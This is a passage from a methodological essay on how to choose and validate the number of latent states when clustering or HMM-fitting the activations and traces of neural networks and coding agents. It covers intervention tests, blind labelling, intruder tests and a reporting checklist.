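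X suggests that the failure in the hard condition is compatible with a smoother representation without four separate regions. A simpler possibility is that the networks in that condition never learned to track the states. The published matrices imply that even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve predictions there by only about 0.019 nats per symbol over always predicting the symbols' overall frequencies. Training in X stopped once a network came within 0.02 nats of the best possible predictor, so a network that ignored the sequence and always predicted those frequencies would have met the target.

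The experiment also doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the number four, because K-means was given it in advance. X concludes that the results don't support literal discrete states in the network. Successful interventions don't change this conclusion, because dividing a continuous belief into four pieces would also produce pieces with different effects.

The most useful comparison for choosing K is between two neighbouring states. To test whether a coding agent distinguishes states B and C, an analyst can replace an activation from B with others from B and with some from C, and compare how much the probabilities of the next action change. If activations from C have no more effect than those from B, there is no evidence that the agent distinguishes the two states at that point. If they have more effect, the analyst should check whether activations from the far side of B have a similarly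 large effect, which would suggest a continuous variable with an arbitrary boundary. Harrasse and colleagues' state swaps can't test this, because they exchanged rules in the fitted statistical model and left the language model unchanged.

Partial replacements are another option. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) mixed original and substituted beliefs in different proportions, and the transformer's predictions fell in between. This would be expected if the variable were continuous, but a network may also respond smoothly to a mixture that never occurs naturally, so checking how often real activations lie between the two states is worthwhile.

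### Names and blind labels

Almost any cluster is easy to name. Someone who reads twenty steps from a state will usually notice something the steps share, and a language model will do the same for thousands of states. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model can give a plausible name to words that occur together for superficial reasons, and a second model may accept that name even though no person would recognise the concept.

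In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each rarely active. A language model explained the features, and an automatic score measured how well the explanations fitted. In many settings, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend a randomised baseline as a routine check.

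Consistent grouping doesn't show that the states are meaningful either. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025), a language model judged whether pairs of sentences used the same grammatical construction. Its judgements sorted the sentences into two groups, and between 71% and 81% of sentences were paired only with others in their own group. When the researchers read the sentences, they found no grammatical difference between the groups.

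Blind labelling is a better test:

1. Write a name and a short definition for each state, using only some of the documents or runs. Write all the definitions together. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) points out that labelling clusters one at a time can give names that are true of one cluster but too vague to distinguish it from the others.
2. Draw new steps from the remaining runs, with equal numbers from each state. Show the steps before and after each one, because an HMM may have used them to choose the state, but hide the state and the position in the run.
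3. Ask people to assign a name to each step, and count how often they agree with the model for every pair of states.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with false states. Giving each run the state sequence of another run keeps the lengths of stay but breaks the connection with the content.

If the names for the false states work nearly as well, the original names are not evidence of anything. People who reliably identify "searching" but confuse the other two states with each other recognise two categories, even if BIC selected three.

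The analyst can also test whether a state is coherent without naming it. In an intruder test, the labeller sees several examples from one state and one from another, and tries to find the odd one out. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one intruder, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Examples from the cluster | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
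|---|---|---|
| Closest to the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Chosen at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Choosing typical examples raised the score far more than choosing an easy intruder, so a report that shows only the most typical steps in each state will make the states look much clearer than they are. The relevant test for choosing K uses random examples and takes the intruder from the nearest state, because an extra state usually splits an existing one.

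A language model can do some of this labelling, but people should check a sample. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on intruder tests correlated with people's, although the model underestimated how interpretable the features were. Schaeffer and colleagues had a separate instance of a language model relabel 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. After they matched synonyms, its main label agreed with the earlier label for all 100 new answers and 96 of the 100 original answers. This shows that the labels are reproducible, but not that people would choose the same categories.

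You can also test whether the states' names carry enough information. In *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025), one language model names a cluster of short biographies, and another, using only the name, tries to identify which biographies belong to it. If a model picks the same steps for two states' names, the second name adds no information.

### Whether there is one true number

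Hennig argues that the true number of clusters depends on the purpose of the analysis, not on the data alone. A biologist separating species needs groups that can contain very different individuals, whereas someone choosing one picture to represent each group in an image database needs the pictures in each group to be alike. These aims can require different clusterings of the same data. Hennig lists thirteen properties that an analyst might want, including small distances within clusters, gaps between them, stability and few clusters, and some of these conflict.

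Hennig also distinguishes realist aims, which concern structure that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, from constructive aims, which only require a useful division. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) makes a similar distinction between finding groups and constructing them. An analyst who divides traces into five stages to make them easier to read has a constructive aim and can simply choose five. An analyst who claims that reasoning training gives a model more states has a realist aim. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) explains that even then, the researcher has to decide what would count as real, because the data alone don't determine it.

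If the number of states depends on the purpose, a researcher could get the preferred number first and describe a suitable purpose afterwards. This would be easy with HDBSCAN, where reasonable-looking settings gave anything from 4 to more than 30 regions. Hennig takes this risk seriously, but answers that clustering becomes scientific "not through uniqueness but through transparent and open communication". Researchers should give reasons for their choices that don't depend on the result they want. If they change their minds after seeing the data, they will usually need to confirm the result on new data.

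Transparency alone would not stop a determined researcher from trying twenty settings and justifying one. Fixing the meaning of "state" and the test before fitting the models does more, because the result can then go against the researcher. The analyst's purpose still determines which question to ask and how much difference to ignore. But an analyst who asks about recognisable categories cannot control whether strangers will tell two states apart, and one who asks about interventions cannot control their effects. The objection is most serious for components and dense regions, where a tolerance or a minimum size can determine the number almost entirely.

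### What to report

A single K hides most of these decisions. A report on latent states should include:

- **The claim.** State whether the states are components, dense regions, recognisable categories or variables that the system uses, and what the analysis is for.
- **The candidate range.** Include K = 1. Explain the upper limit, and say so if the chosen K is at that limit.
- **The criterion curves.** Give the log-likelihood, AIC, BIC and held-out likelihood for every K, with the number of random starts. If ICL or another measure chose a different K, report that too.
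- **The size of the data and the model.** Give the numbers of observations, of independent documents or runs, and of parameters that each state adds. The gain per observation that BIC required should appear next to the gain that the last state achieved.
- **The preparation.** List the layers, the unit of analysis, the number of dimensions and the share of variance they keep, the shape of the covariance matrices, any filtering or rescaling, and which models or tasks the analyst pooled.
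- **The neighbouring models.** Show which state splits or disappears at K − 1 and K + 1, and whether the main conclusion changes. If two values of K remain reasonable, report both, as Pohle and colleagues do in the last of their six steps.
- **The states themselves.** For each one, give its share of the steps, its average stay, the number of runs in which it occurs and some randomly chosen examples.
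- **The tests of meaning.** Report blind labelling and interventions with their shuffled, random or untrained controls, including any states that failed.
- **The order of decisions.** Say which choices came before the analyst saw the results, and which data remained unused until the end.

These results are best kept separate, because one overall score would hide what a clustering is good at. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) reports different aspects of quality side by side for the same reason.

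For the invented 500-step agent from the first worked example, the report could state that BIC was lowest with three states, out of a range of one to five, and was 14 points lower than with two. AIC selected four states and ICL selected two. Adding the third state raised the log-likelihood by 0.070 nats per step, more than the 0.056 needed to lower BIC. If the third state split "searching" into two halves that blind labellers could not tell apart, the report would claim two recognisable activities and a third component that improves the fit. Without an intervention on the agent's activations, the report would make no claim about how many states the agent uses.
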